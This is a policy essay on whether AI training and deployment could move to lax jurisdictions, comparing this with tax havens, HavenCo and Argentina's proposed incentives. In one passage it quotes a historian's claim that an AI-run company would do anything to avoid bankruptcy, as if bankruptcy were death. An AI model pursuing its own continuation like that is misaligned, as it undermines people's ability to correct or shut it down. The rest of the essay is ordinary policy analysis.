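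Analysts disagree about how much the exemption for American companies matters. Michel argues that it hardly weakens the scheme because these companies already paid more tax than others. Contreras and colleagues measured a larger effect of the minimum tax when they left American groups out of the sample. They attribute this partly to the existing American tax and partly to a temporary exemption under the global rules. Koch and colleagues are more sceptical. They cite research in which an earlier version of the American tax did not significantly reduce profit shifting by American multinationals, and point out that Bermuda and Cayman together hold a substantial share of American investment abroad. Bermuda now has its own 15% tax, so the gap is clearer in Cayman.

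The US exemption will cost other governments some revenue. Britain will lose about £600 million a year, which will reduce its expected income from the minimum tax to £1.6 billion, according to official estimates in Morning Star's *Britain losing £600m a year from US exemption*. The loss is more than a quarter of what Britain would have collected.

Supporters of the deal see it as better than a collapse of the whole scheme, which seemed possible while Congress was considering retaliation. Sarson takes this view in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*. Critics object that the most powerful multinationals have escaped a tax that others must pay, and some now look to the United Nations for better rules, RegFollower reports. Zorka Milin, who campaigns for corporate transparency, combines the two positions in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, saying the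 package "simultaneously waters down and preserves the global minimum tax."

Milin's description fits the rules well. The deal kept the havens' own top-up taxes but removed the threat that had made it pointless for havens to leave American groups untaxed. It may also encourage companies to move their headquarters to the United States, or lead other large economies to seek their own exemptions, as Brazil already has. Each further exemption would make the minimum tax depend more on the havens' willingness to collect it. The participating governments have promised to review the arrangement by 2029 and to act if it has disadvantaged other countries' companies or encouraged profit shifting.

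## Can AI computing move offshore as easily as a flag or a profit?

Companies can change where they book profits, and shipowners can change a ship's flag, by filing paperwork, without moving factories or changing sailing routes. An AI developer can move its legal address just as easily. But training a frontier model takes a very large building full of chips, and a country must have such a building on its territory to host the training.

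### What a large training run needs

Building a large AI data centre costs far more than registering a trust in the Cayman Islands, which costs $500. The largest AI data centre tracked by the research group Epoch AI is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI. In late November 2026 its computing equipment could draw 1,246 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts used by the city of San Diego. In August, when the site had reached 946 megawatts, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated its capital cost at $35.8 billion and projected that this would rise to $58 billion by early 2027.

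Epoch AI estimates data centers' power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about four in five of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing hundreds of dollars with tens of billions.

Building a data center takes time as well as money. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs around two years and a few thousand construction workers to build. Some projects go faster. xAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days. The waiting times below come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

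| What the developer does | Investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buys chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Builds a data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Builds a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |

Most tax havens generate too little electricity to host frontier AI training. Epoch AI calculates that a site needing 3.3 gigawatts would take about 0.5% of the power generated in the United States, but 9% of Britain's. Bermuda or the Cayman Islands could not power even a much smaller site. A haven for frontier training would have to be a country with gigawatts to spare, such as a large gas producer.

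Unlike a secret bank account, a gigawatt data centre would also be easy to find. Its closely packed chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Outsiders may still not know who is using the machines inside.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued and a country took two years to copy today's largest site, the largest site by then would have about eleven times as much capacity as the copy. Growth may slow, because the largest site now planned would have less than twice the power of Colossus 2. But newer chips will do more computing per watt.

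Matching an older model keeps getting easier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which would cut it to an eighth in two years. It concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) finds that countries such as Brazil and Mexico could afford to train a usable model below the frontier, partly by letting the training run longer. So the cost of a new site protects a rule about the most advanced models much better than a rule about a fixed, dangerous ability, because a poorer host could reach that ability a few years later.

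### Why the cheapest countries attract little investment

Many countries have cheap power, and some would like to sell computing instead of gas. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, built a trade model for the World Bank to see which of 85 countries could sell computing. In the model, each country has a limited capacity and a production cost that depends on hardware, electricity, climate and buildings. The cost figures exclude energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are.

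A foreign buyer may face two further costs. One is delay as data travels, which the model applies to inference but not to training. The other is a "sovereignty premium", an extra cost that reflects how far the buyer's country distrusts the seller's. Let c be the cost of production abroad, d the proportional cost of delay, s the premium and h the cost of computing at home. In simplified form, the buyer goes abroad if

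c(1 + d)(1 + s) < h.

The margin for c is small. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of computing, and chips cost much the same everywhere, so production costs differ between countries by only 12% to 20%. If a foreign site is 15% cheaper than one at home, a premium of 18% would cancel the advantage for training, where d is zero.

Borrowing costs can do the same. A developing-country operator that relies on local finance may pay much more for capital than Amazon or Microsoft. Lokshin calculates that a gap of 10 percentage points adds about $0.29 to the cost of running one chip for an hour, roughly four times the $0.07 difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers.

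Several developing countries rank among the cheapest producers in the model. Once Lokshin adds distrust among buyers in rich OECD countries, nearly all the developing countries' exports disappear. The limiting factor is what Lokshin calls institutional credibility, which includes enforceable data rules, stable regulation, reliable power contracts, access to finance and good relations with buyers' governments.

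Actual investment fits this account. Kyrgyzstan is potentially the cheapest producer, but it has 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil receive the most foreign investment in data centres among developing countries, and their costs are in the middle of the ranking.

The model is weaker evidence than the investment pattern because it takes governance as an input. Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) lists World Bank scores for the rule of law and regulatory quality among the data, along with an index of grid reliability that combines governance scores with Lokshin's own ratings. It lists no record of what distrustful buyers have paid. The model therefore shows that a modest premium would stop the trade, but not that buyers demand one of that size.

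Still, the result closely matches Dharmapala and Hines's finding that successful tax havens are well governed, because customers in both cases must trust the host. But a tax haven did not need the goodwill of the governments whose taxes it helped people avoid. Switzerland could hide French money for decades without needing anything from France. Lokshin's list, by contrast, includes good relations with the buyers' governments, which a country would put at risk by helping buyers escape those governments' safety rules.

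Lokshin's buyers, though, are ordinary customers who are not looking for lax rules. A developer who wanted lax rules would count them as a discount. If a safety rule added 25% to the cost of training, an 18% premium would not keep that developer at home. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure*, a second World Bank paper (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), lists limited regulatory friction among a country's advantages in cloud services, alongside skilled workers and low systemic risk. Light rules can help a host that is already safe and capable, but they are a poor substitute for safety or capability.

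### Where the chips are

Cloud companies rent out computing from "regions", clusters of data centres near a named city. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) counted the regions that the six largest providers, three American and three Chinese, had in October 2023, and recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered. It found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 101 of them, in 30 countries, had the graphics chips that AI uses, and nearly half of those 101 regions were in China (27) or the United States (22).

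| Group | Best chips on offer in October 2023 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100, suited to training | The United States, China and 15 others, including Britain, Japan, Singapore and India |
| Compute South | V100, better suited to running finished models | 13, including Argentina, Brazil, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All others, including the United Arab Emirates |

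The H100, then the most powerful GPU, was available in eight cloud regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands. American export controls explain its absence from China but not from everywhere else. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed suggested that providers had put their strongest clusters near the first large customers, who were American. Developers elsewhere could then train their models in the United States with little loss of performance, which gave providers less reason to build more clusters abroad. An American developer could likewise train remotely on a cluster in a haven, if one existed.

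The census counted regions rather than chips, and left out Google's own chips and the private clusters companies build for themselves. It also went out of date quickly. Malaysia had only the oldest of the three chips in 2023, but Epoch AI now tracks large AI sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, and Chinese companies train some of their latest models in the country. Armenia had no cloud region in the census but is now installing 50,000 AI chips in a $4 billion project, according to Lokshin. A country can therefore become a plausible host for training within about three years if it can get money and chips.

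Catching up with the largest sites is much harder. The five sites with the most power in November 2026 were all in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese chips has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

### Who runs the machines

A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, is subject to Malaysian law, but the company that runs it may also be subject to another country's. International law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies. The United States could therefore order an American cloud company to keep records of its foreign customers, check what models they are training, or refuse to serve them, even if the machines are in Malaysia.

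In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this might apply. They collected data on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion, and recorded each one's operator. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
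|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Almost none | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

About 54% of the world's capacity is in the United States, according to a market research firm that Richardson and colleagues cite. If American companies run 48% of the rest, the United States has some legal hold on about 76% of the total (54% + 46% × 48%).

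This figure is rough. It counts every unidentified operator as non-American. If American companies ran the same share of the projects with unidentified operators as they do of the rest, about 75% by value, the total would be 88%. But public information on China is poor, so the data probably miss many Chinese sites that the United States cannot reach. The calculation also uses planned investment as a stand-in for working machines. Richardson and colleagues found many of the projects by asking a search tool about each country's "sovereign compute projects", a phrase that could favour projects with state backing.

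A legal hold is also weaker than control, because the host country may order the operator to do the opposite. The two governments would then have to negotiate, and other home states have much less bargaining power than the United States. The data centres that European companies operate abroad have so little total value that the EU could hardly enforce an AI rule through them. If the United States had lax rules, its hold on foreign data centres would not help stricter governments.

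Countries can also get computing from companies other than the American cloud providers. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects without a known American or Chinese operator in places such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. But the chips they could identify in AI projects were all American-designed. They also found reports of serious trouble, such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers, in 12% of all projects. The usual causes were politics or regulation in the host country, or a shortage of money, power, skilled people or chips.

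### Training, deployment or only an address

The difficulties described so far fall mostly on whoever builds the site, and a developer can rent instead. Even the leading companies rent; Anthropic and the coding company Cursor both use SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. How much a developer could avoid by renting in a lax country depends on what it moves there.

| What the haven hosts | What has to move | Rules the developer might avoid | What stays within other states' reach |
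|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Code and data, to a very large site | Limits on how to build and test a model | The chip supply, the site's operator, the developer's staff and customers |
| Deployment | A copy of the finished model | Limits on what a model may do for users | Customers, payments and local access to the service |
| A legal address | Registration papers | Rules that depend on where a company is incorporated | Staff, machines and customers |

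Training is the hardest kind of AI computing to move abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that training a frontier model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects a cost of one to three billion for late 2027. That is far less than the price of a data centre, but far more than the $30 million or so of chips that a developer can rent without waiting. Unlike a smaller developer, which could start within days, a frontier developer would have to find one of the few sites large enough and persuade its owner to commit much of it for months.

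A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about four and a half hours. The new host then needs enough chips to answer users' requests. Serving a hundred million people would require another huge site, but a small cluster may be enough for a fraud or a disinformation campaign. The election meddlers in Nussbaum's example would need only a deployment haven.

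Distance is less of an obstacle than the common advice to keep inference near users suggests. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words. Few people would notice the added delay in a written answer, though it matters more for voice assistants, games and self-driving cars.

Changing its legal address is the cheapest way for an AI company to move offshore, but it usually achieves the least. A government that regulates training on its territory or sales to its residents can do so wherever the company is registered. A new address can still lower the company's tax bill, as it does for other multinationals, and free it from a rule that applies only to firms incorporated at home. A small island could therefore sell registrations to AI companies even though it could never host their training.

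A developer that publishes a model's weights may not need a haven for deployment. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes letting weights spread widely and attaching safeguards to the hardware that runs them. This would work only if the safeguards also covered machines in lax countries.

### HavenCo

In 2000 a start-up called HavenCo tried to sell computer hosting under lax rules. Its founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, installed servers on Sealand, a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the British coast. A former pirate radio broadcaster, Roy Bates, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann 2012) reconstructs what happened from company documents, British archives and the founders' own accounts.

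HavenCo offered to host material that other countries prohibited or that their courts might demand, such as online casinos and company records. It banned spam, hacking, child pornography and laundering drug money. The founders hoped for as much as $65 million in revenue by the end of the third year, but they got about ten customers, most of them gambling sites.

Most companies had little use for HavenCo. If a firm has offices in New York, a court there can order it to hand over its records, wherever they are kept, and can jail people who refuse. Casinos that wanted to take payments in a country had to incorporate there, and then usually rented their servers there too. HavenCo also cost about ten times as much as similar hosting on land. The Tibetan government in exile, an early client, later used an internet company in Arkansas, where American free-speech law protected it well enough.

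The company also depended on the countries it claimed to have escaped. Its main internet cable ran to England, and HavenCo lost the connection for two months when its provider went bankrupt. The satellite link that replaced it was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. Sealand's head of security counted on Britain to keep foreign powers and terrorists away. HavenCo's legal address was also outside Sealand, first in Anguilla and then in Cyprus.

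HavenCo's greatest weakness was its dependence on the Bates family, whose decisions were law on Sealand. In its business plan, HavenCo had called a breach of contract by the family "unlikely". In 2002 the family blocked a plan to stream films from the platform, fearing that the United States would complain to Britain. That November the family agreed to take over the company and restructure its debts. According to Lackey, the family broke the agreement within days, kept his computers and never paid the $220,000 he was owed. He described HavenCo as "effectively 'nationalized'". Roy Bates's son Michael disputes this account and says he too had put in a lot of money and work for almost no return.

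Lackey could hardly sue, because a foreign court that could make Sealand pay its debts could also make it take down a website, and HavenCo had been selling protection from such orders. Legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu had earlier attributed the company's failure to governments' power over the banks and other intermediaries it needed. Grimmelmann thinks this is true but incomplete, and argues that HavenCo failed "not from too much law but from too little." The company needed law to restrain Sealand, but a platform with fewer than ten residents had no independent courts to apply it.

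Sealand was an extreme case. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have courts, power stations, several internet cables and undisputed sovereignty, so HavenCo's technical and legal troubles are a poor guide to how computing would fare there. Its shortage of customers is more relevant, because an AI company with staff and sales in a strict country is still subject to that country's courts, wherever its computers are. Lackey lost a few computers and $220,000, but the owner of a site like Colossus 2 could lose tens of billions of dollars if its host turned against it.

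People who only wanted to break copyright law didn't need HavenCo either. They used file-sharing networks, which were free and ran on their own computers. Models with published weights could take customers from an AI deployment haven in the same way, since anyone with enough chips can run them at home.

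## Which governments offer AI firms light rules, and have firms moved?

Argentina's government hopes to attract AI companies by promising to leave AI unregulated. In a Financial Times article quoted by Futurism, President Javier Milei wrote that Buenos Aires could "become for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail." The government also hopes to attract companies with two bills. One would cut taxes on very large investments in new industries, and the other would let AI agents run companies.

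The Super RIGI tax bill covers projects of at least $1 billion. Besides the 15% tax rate, it would let a company deduct 60% of its investment in the first year and 20% in each of the next two, according to El Litoral's *El Senado busca el dictamen del super-Rigi* (2026). The company could also carry losses forward indefinitely. A company that spent $1 billion on a data centre earning $300 million a year before deducting that cost would owe no income tax for three years, $30 million in the fourth, and $45 million a year after that. Under the existing RIGI investment scheme, which has a 25% rate, it would eventually owe $75 million a year.

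The lower house passed the bill in June by 130 votes to 106, with 7 abstentions, according to Los Andes' *El Súper RIGI ya tiene media sanción*. Perfil's *Aliados del Gobierno trabaron el dictamen del Súper RIGI* (2026) reports that four senators allied with the government refused to sign the committee report on 2 September because they wanted protection for Argentine suppliers. The committees approved an amended text on 20 November. It was still before the full Senate on 4 December, according to Balza's *Diputados sesionará dos veces a mediados de diciembre* (2026). The lower house must also approve the changes and plans to take up the bill on 17 December.

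The bill also promises investors about 30 years of stable rules. Premici's *El Senado avanza con el Súper RIGI* (2026), an article for an outlet hostile to Milei, says that no new tax, currency, economic or environmental law could reduce an approved project's profits. Foreign tribunals would hear disputes. The promise of stable rules could matter more for AI safety than the tax rate. Milei's promise not to regulate doesn't bind later governments, but if "economic" law turned out to include safety rules, a later government might have to exempt a training site from them or compensate its owner.

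### Why Argentina wants AI companies

Argentina has about 46 million people, far more than the typical haven, so a tax cut for every company would cost it a lot of revenue. The Super RIGI avoids most of this cost by covering only industries that Argentina lacks or has just begun to develop. Established companies would keep paying the ordinary rates, which rise to 35% on large profits. Caribbean islands similarly separated foreign business from local business.

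Most havens had few natural resources to sell, but Argentina has surplus gas and wind power far from its customers. ABC News reports that Pampa Energía, a large power company, wants to supply a data centre near the Vaca Muerta shale field with gas-fired electricity. The data centre would in effect export the gas as computing. Rubén Etcheverry, an official in the surrounding province of Neuquén, says that being at the end of the world used to be a disadvantage, but that energy shortages elsewhere now lead investors to look at Argentina.

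Milei's ministers also hope to profit from other countries' rules, as havens did when their neighbours raised taxes. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, argued that Europe risks losing AI production unless it changes its company law as Argentina plans to, according to osna.fm's *Argentina Plans Legal Framework for Humanless AI Companies*. But Milei is a libertarian who opposes most regulation and would probably want light AI rules even if no foreign company asked for them. Argentina's offer therefore depends more on who is president than Cayman's did, because Cayman's whole economy came to rely on offshore finance.

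The benefits to Argentines are uncertain. Emiliano Kargieman, co-founder of the developer Sur Energy, expects a proposed $25 billion data centre to need only about 100 workers once it is running. ABC News notes that the bill does not require companies to reserve computing capacity for local users or to disclose their energy and water use. Universidad Austral's *Mega AI data centers* (2026) adds that the bill contains no environmental requirements, unlike schemes elsewhere in the region. Argentina's gains would have to come mainly from energy sales, construction and the taxes that remain.

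Argentina also lacks the reputation for reliable government that helped tax havens. It defaulted on its debt for the ninth time in 2020. Its government was paying 10.7 percentage points more than the United States to borrow in dollars, according to market figures published with Premici's article. If the owner of the $1 billion data centre borrowed the full cost at the same premium, it would pay an extra $107 million a year in interest, but would eventually save only $30 million a year in tax by paying 15% instead of the RIGI's 25%. A large American company could borrow more cheaply at home, but would still have to consider what a future Argentine government might do to the building.

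The 30-year guarantee and the foreign tribunals are meant to reassure such a company. They give Argentina some of the credibility of other countries' courts, but a tribunal cannot make a government pay promptly. After its 2001 crisis, Argentina faced more than 40 claims from foreign investors and resisted paying some of the awards for years.

### Companies run by AI agents

The other bill would create a "non-human corporation", which could sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, points out that even the most autonomous version must have a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. A human promoter would also have unlimited liability for the obligations the company takes on when it is formed.

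The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI may behave recklessly because nobody can send it to prison. Milei replied in an official statement, Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), that if AI-run companies are riskier than others, their victims have a greater need for a legal entity with assets they can claim. Harari had also written that an AI would do everything to avoid bankruptcy, because bankruptcy would be the equivalent of death. Milei replied that an AI would then have more to lose than a human executive and should be more careful.

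The argument about assets works only if the company has enough to cover the damage it does. A company with $1,000 in the bank can do far more than $1,000 of damage, and limited liability protects whoever set it up. The argument about bankruptcy is weaker, because a developer could run copies of the same agent in a hundred companies and still have the agent if one went bankrupt. Experts told the news agency EFE that the bill would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

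Of the products that havens have offered, the non-human corporation most resembles the one-person companies that the British Virgin Islands introduced in 1984. Argentina would sell a legal address, and the computers could be anywhere, so it could attract such companies without building new data centres. Other countries would still decide for themselves whether to let these companies open bank accounts or trade.

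### Visitors and letters of intent

Visitor logs show that Milei or his aides met the investor Peter Thiel and representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to ABC News. Perfil's *Milei recibió a directivos de Tesla y DayOne Data* (2026) reports that Milei received executives from Tesla and the data-centre company DayOne in September.

The largest proposal is Stargate Argentina, a data centre in Patagonia of up to 500 megawatts. Milei's office announced it in October 2025, two weeks before midterm elections, as an investment of up to $25 billion. OpenAI was more cautious in its own announcement, which said it had signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy to "explore" a project and welcomed a "potential opportunity" to buy computing from it. OpenAI did not plan to invest any money, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025).

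The Buenos Aires Times' *Chau GPT?* (2026) reported that nobody had presented the project to the government by May 2026. Darío Clemente, who tracks applications to the existing investment scheme on behalf of an environmental group, said the companies had given no location, amounts or timetable. Sur Energy had hoped to start building in 2026. In September, The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports* still gave 2027 as the date for a first 100 megawatts.

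Several smaller proposals, including a $1.4 billion site in Neuquén, also lack customers or investors. TechRepublic's *Tech Firms Plan Billion-Dollar AI Data Centers in Patagonia* warns that the region first needs major upgrades to its power grid and network connections. A draft resolution in the Cámara de Diputados, Argentina's lower house, asks the government which data centres are operating, which are under construction and which have only been announced.

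Meanwhile, Amazon is going ahead with a very large data centre in Chile and Google is building one in Uruguay, Miller reported for Reuters in September. In 2024 Chile's government proposed a law regulating AI by level of risk, so the prospect of regulation did not put Amazon off. Hadassa Lutz, who advises data-centre companies, told Miller that "saying you have power is not enough." Some investors may be waiting for the Super RIGI and the 2027 presidential election. If they commit after the bill passes, it will be hard to tell whether they came for the tax cut, the legal guarantees or the lack of AI rules.

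### Abu Dhabi, Próspera and Riyadh

The United Arab Emirates competes for AI firms mainly by offering energy and capital. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and where OpenAI would be an early customer. The campus needs American chips, and the United States attaches conditions to their export. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

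Those requirements are mainly meant to keep chips and technology away from China, and they do not limit what models a customer may train. But they give a foreign government some knowledge of what happens in the data centre, which few customers of a traditional haven would have accepted. The Emirates also have their own provisions on evaluating AI, so their offer differs greatly from Milei's.

Próspera, a private zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, offers light rules but little electricity or money. Companies in regulated industries there can choose to follow another country's regulations or propose their own. The zone invites technology companies, though its best-known customers have sold experimental medical treatments. It could give a small AI company an address and permissive rules, but not enough electricity for a large training run. Honduras's Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional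 in 2024. Próspera's owners had already brought a claim of nearly $11 billion against the country over an earlier attempt to abolish the zones.

Saudi Arabia has proposed hosting computers under foreign law. The idea comes from the "data embassy", a data centre that a country keeps abroad under its own jurisdiction. Estonia agreed in 2017 to keep copies of important government records in Luxembourg, where local officials need permission to enter the data centre. A draft Saudi law of April 2025 would extend the idea to commercial AI. In one version, a Saudi provider could host a foreign customer's data under the law of an approved foreign state, whose courts could issue orders about the data.

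A strict country could use a data embassy to keep its own rules in force on machines abroad. A developer might also try to choose the law of a lax country, if Saudi Arabia approved that country. Whether the data embassy becomes a haven therefore depends on which countries Saudi Arabia approves and whether their laws cover only the data or also the training of models.

| Offer | Power, tax or capital | Relief from AI safety rules | Main obstacle |
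|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Gas, wind, land and a proposed 15% tax rate | A presidential promise, perhaps with a 30-year guarantee | Unstable politics and weak infrastructure |
| Abu Dhabi | Energy and state-backed capital | Not the main attraction | American conditions on chips |
| Próspera | Low taxes, little power | A choice of regulations, not specific to AI | A dispute with its host state |
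| Saudi Arabia's draft law | Energy and state-backed capital | Depends on the foreign law that applies | Needs agreements with other states |

### What companies have moved

Companies have moved computing abroad because of regulation, but the regulation was rarely about AI safety. Alibaba and ByteDance train models in South-East Asia because of American chip controls. From 2019 to 2022, Singapore stopped approving most new data centres to save power and land, and developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. The AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, which made it easier to deal with American investors and suppliers.

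No leading developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters, research staff or main training sites abroad to escape a safety rule. Developers tend to open research offices where researchers already live. OpenAI opened one in Zurich in 2024 after hiring three scientists who worked there for Google DeepMind. OpenAI's Stargate programme includes sites in Norway and Britain as well as the Emirates, according to The Next Web. Neither Norway nor Britain advertises freedom from AI rules.

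This is weaker evidence against relocation than it seems, because few countries had strict rules on training for developers to escape. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU wherever they trained them, so developers who sell there can't avoid the Act by training in Patagonia. A country that banned certain kinds of training would give developers a much stronger reason to leave, but no country has yet imposed such a ban on a large developer.

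Companies have more often delayed or withheld products in the EU than relocated. Google's chatbot Bard arrived there in July 2023, about two months after its release in most of the world, because the Irish privacy regulator had questions. Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold its models that handle images as well as text from the EU, and its licence for Llama 3.2 barred developers based there from using them. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU until spring 2025, citing EU competition law. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in February 2025, more than two months after its American release.

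Most of these delays lasted months, and the companies that gave reasons blamed privacy or competition law more often than AI safety rules. A delayed launch also doesn't move the developer's staff or machines. Lancieri and colleagues would call such a delay withdrawal from a market rather than evasion.

### Threatening to leave

A company can benefit if a government merely believes it might relocate. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich.

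In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) cites Altman's warning as an example of how companies and governments use competition to argue against oversight. Politicians hear that each safety rule will make their country lose its lead, so they weaken the rule, which gives rival countries a reason to weaken theirs. Abiri argues that nobody gains a lasting advantage this way because AI capabilities spread too quickly. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

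Such warnings can work even when governments doubt them. Let b be the chance, in a government's view, that a company will leave, V the value of keeping the company, and R the value of the rule. The government does better to drop the rule if

bV > R.

If a company is worth $2 billion a year to a country and the government sees a 10% chance that a rule will drive it away, the expected loss is $200 million a year. The government would drop the rule if it were worth $150 million a year, even though it thinks the company will probably stay. The benefits of safety rules are also hard to measure and go partly to other countries, so governments will often undervalue them.

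Companies can apply the same pressure by promising investment. In 2024 and 2025, Britain's government consulted on letting developers train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI wanted a broader exception without the opt-out, and said in its response that Britain had a rare chance to become the AI capital of Europe if it avoided uncertain policy. OpenAI did not threaten to leave, but the government could easily infer that the investment might go elsewhere.

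Companies also have a reasonable case, because an unclear rule can delay a product for months even if the company is willing to comply. Meta complained that European regulators would not tell it clearly which data it could use. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. Most of these companies have factories, staff and customers in Europe and could not easily leave, so their complaint is hard to dismiss as a bluff. That November the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's requirements, though American pressure and unfinished technical standards also contributed.

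Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. That flow is weak evidence that regulation attracts investment, because rich countries with many customers tend to have more of both. The United States has lighter rules than the EU and has attracted far more AI investment, for reasons that include capital, talent and existing technology companies. A review of environmental regulation by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato gives Abiri better support, as it found generally small effects on competitiveness. But pollution controls are usually a small part of a factory's costs. Testing a model before release may also be a small part of an AI company's costs, while a limit on the size of the models it may train could make it lose its whole position in the market.

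## Which of the pressures used on havens could work on a lax AI jurisdiction?

Governments that fear losing AI companies can weaken their rules or make it less useful for companies to move. They have made other havens less useful by inspecting ships in port, grading countries' laws, taxing multinationals' foreign profits and penalising banks that hide accounts. All these methods have AI versions, though some need information that governments cannot easily get.

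### Conditions on selling a model

Port inspectors check a ship's condition no matter where it is registered. A government could likewise let a company sell an AI model only if the company had trained and tested it to a set standard, no matter where the training took place. Marwala's "governance passport" would work this way. A developer could then train a model in Patagonia but would still have to meet the European standard to sell it to European customers.

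The EU's AI Act already does some of this. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and foreign providers generally have to appoint a representative there. The strictest duties apply to providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which the Act treats as a sign of great capability. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and market restrictions. It can also demand documents and access to the model, including its source code.

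The Act's copyright duty covers how a model was trained. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even if it trained the model in a country where the copying was legal. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. They could extend this principle to safety, for example by requiring developers to test a model at set points during training.

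Developers would find it hard to follow rules on training in only one market. A developer can switch off a feature for Europeans, but it would have to pay for two training runs to sell them a safely trained model and everyone else a different one. Suppose the EU's standard adds $500 million to the cost of a model. If the developer expects $2 billion of profit from EU customers, it will follow the standard and probably sell the same model everywhere. If it expected only $50 million of profit from a country that made the same demand, it would leave that market.

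The Commission would need to know how the developer trained the model, and training is harder to inspect than a ship's engine room. Testers can measure what a finished model does, but they can't tell from its answers whether the developer skipped a test halfway through training or left a copy on an insecure server. The Commission would have to rely on the developer's records, and it has no right to enter a data centre in Argentina to check them.

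A sales condition also misses models that nobody sells. Tankers carrying Russian oil avoid European inspectors by staying out of European ports, and a developer could similarly avoid the Commission by using a model only for its own research. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Conditions on sales are therefore effective against companies that serve the public but do little about accidents and misuse inside a developer's own laboratory.

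### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Like FATF, it would examine whether a country had adopted the common standards and whether it could enforce them. Governments that joined would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, or goods made using those products. They could also stop exporting AI models and inputs to uncertified countries.

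The proposal borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. It publishes the results, and national regulators act on them. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight doesn't meet the UN agency's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the EU have related policies, so a government must meet at least some of the standards if its airlines want to fly to the largest markets.

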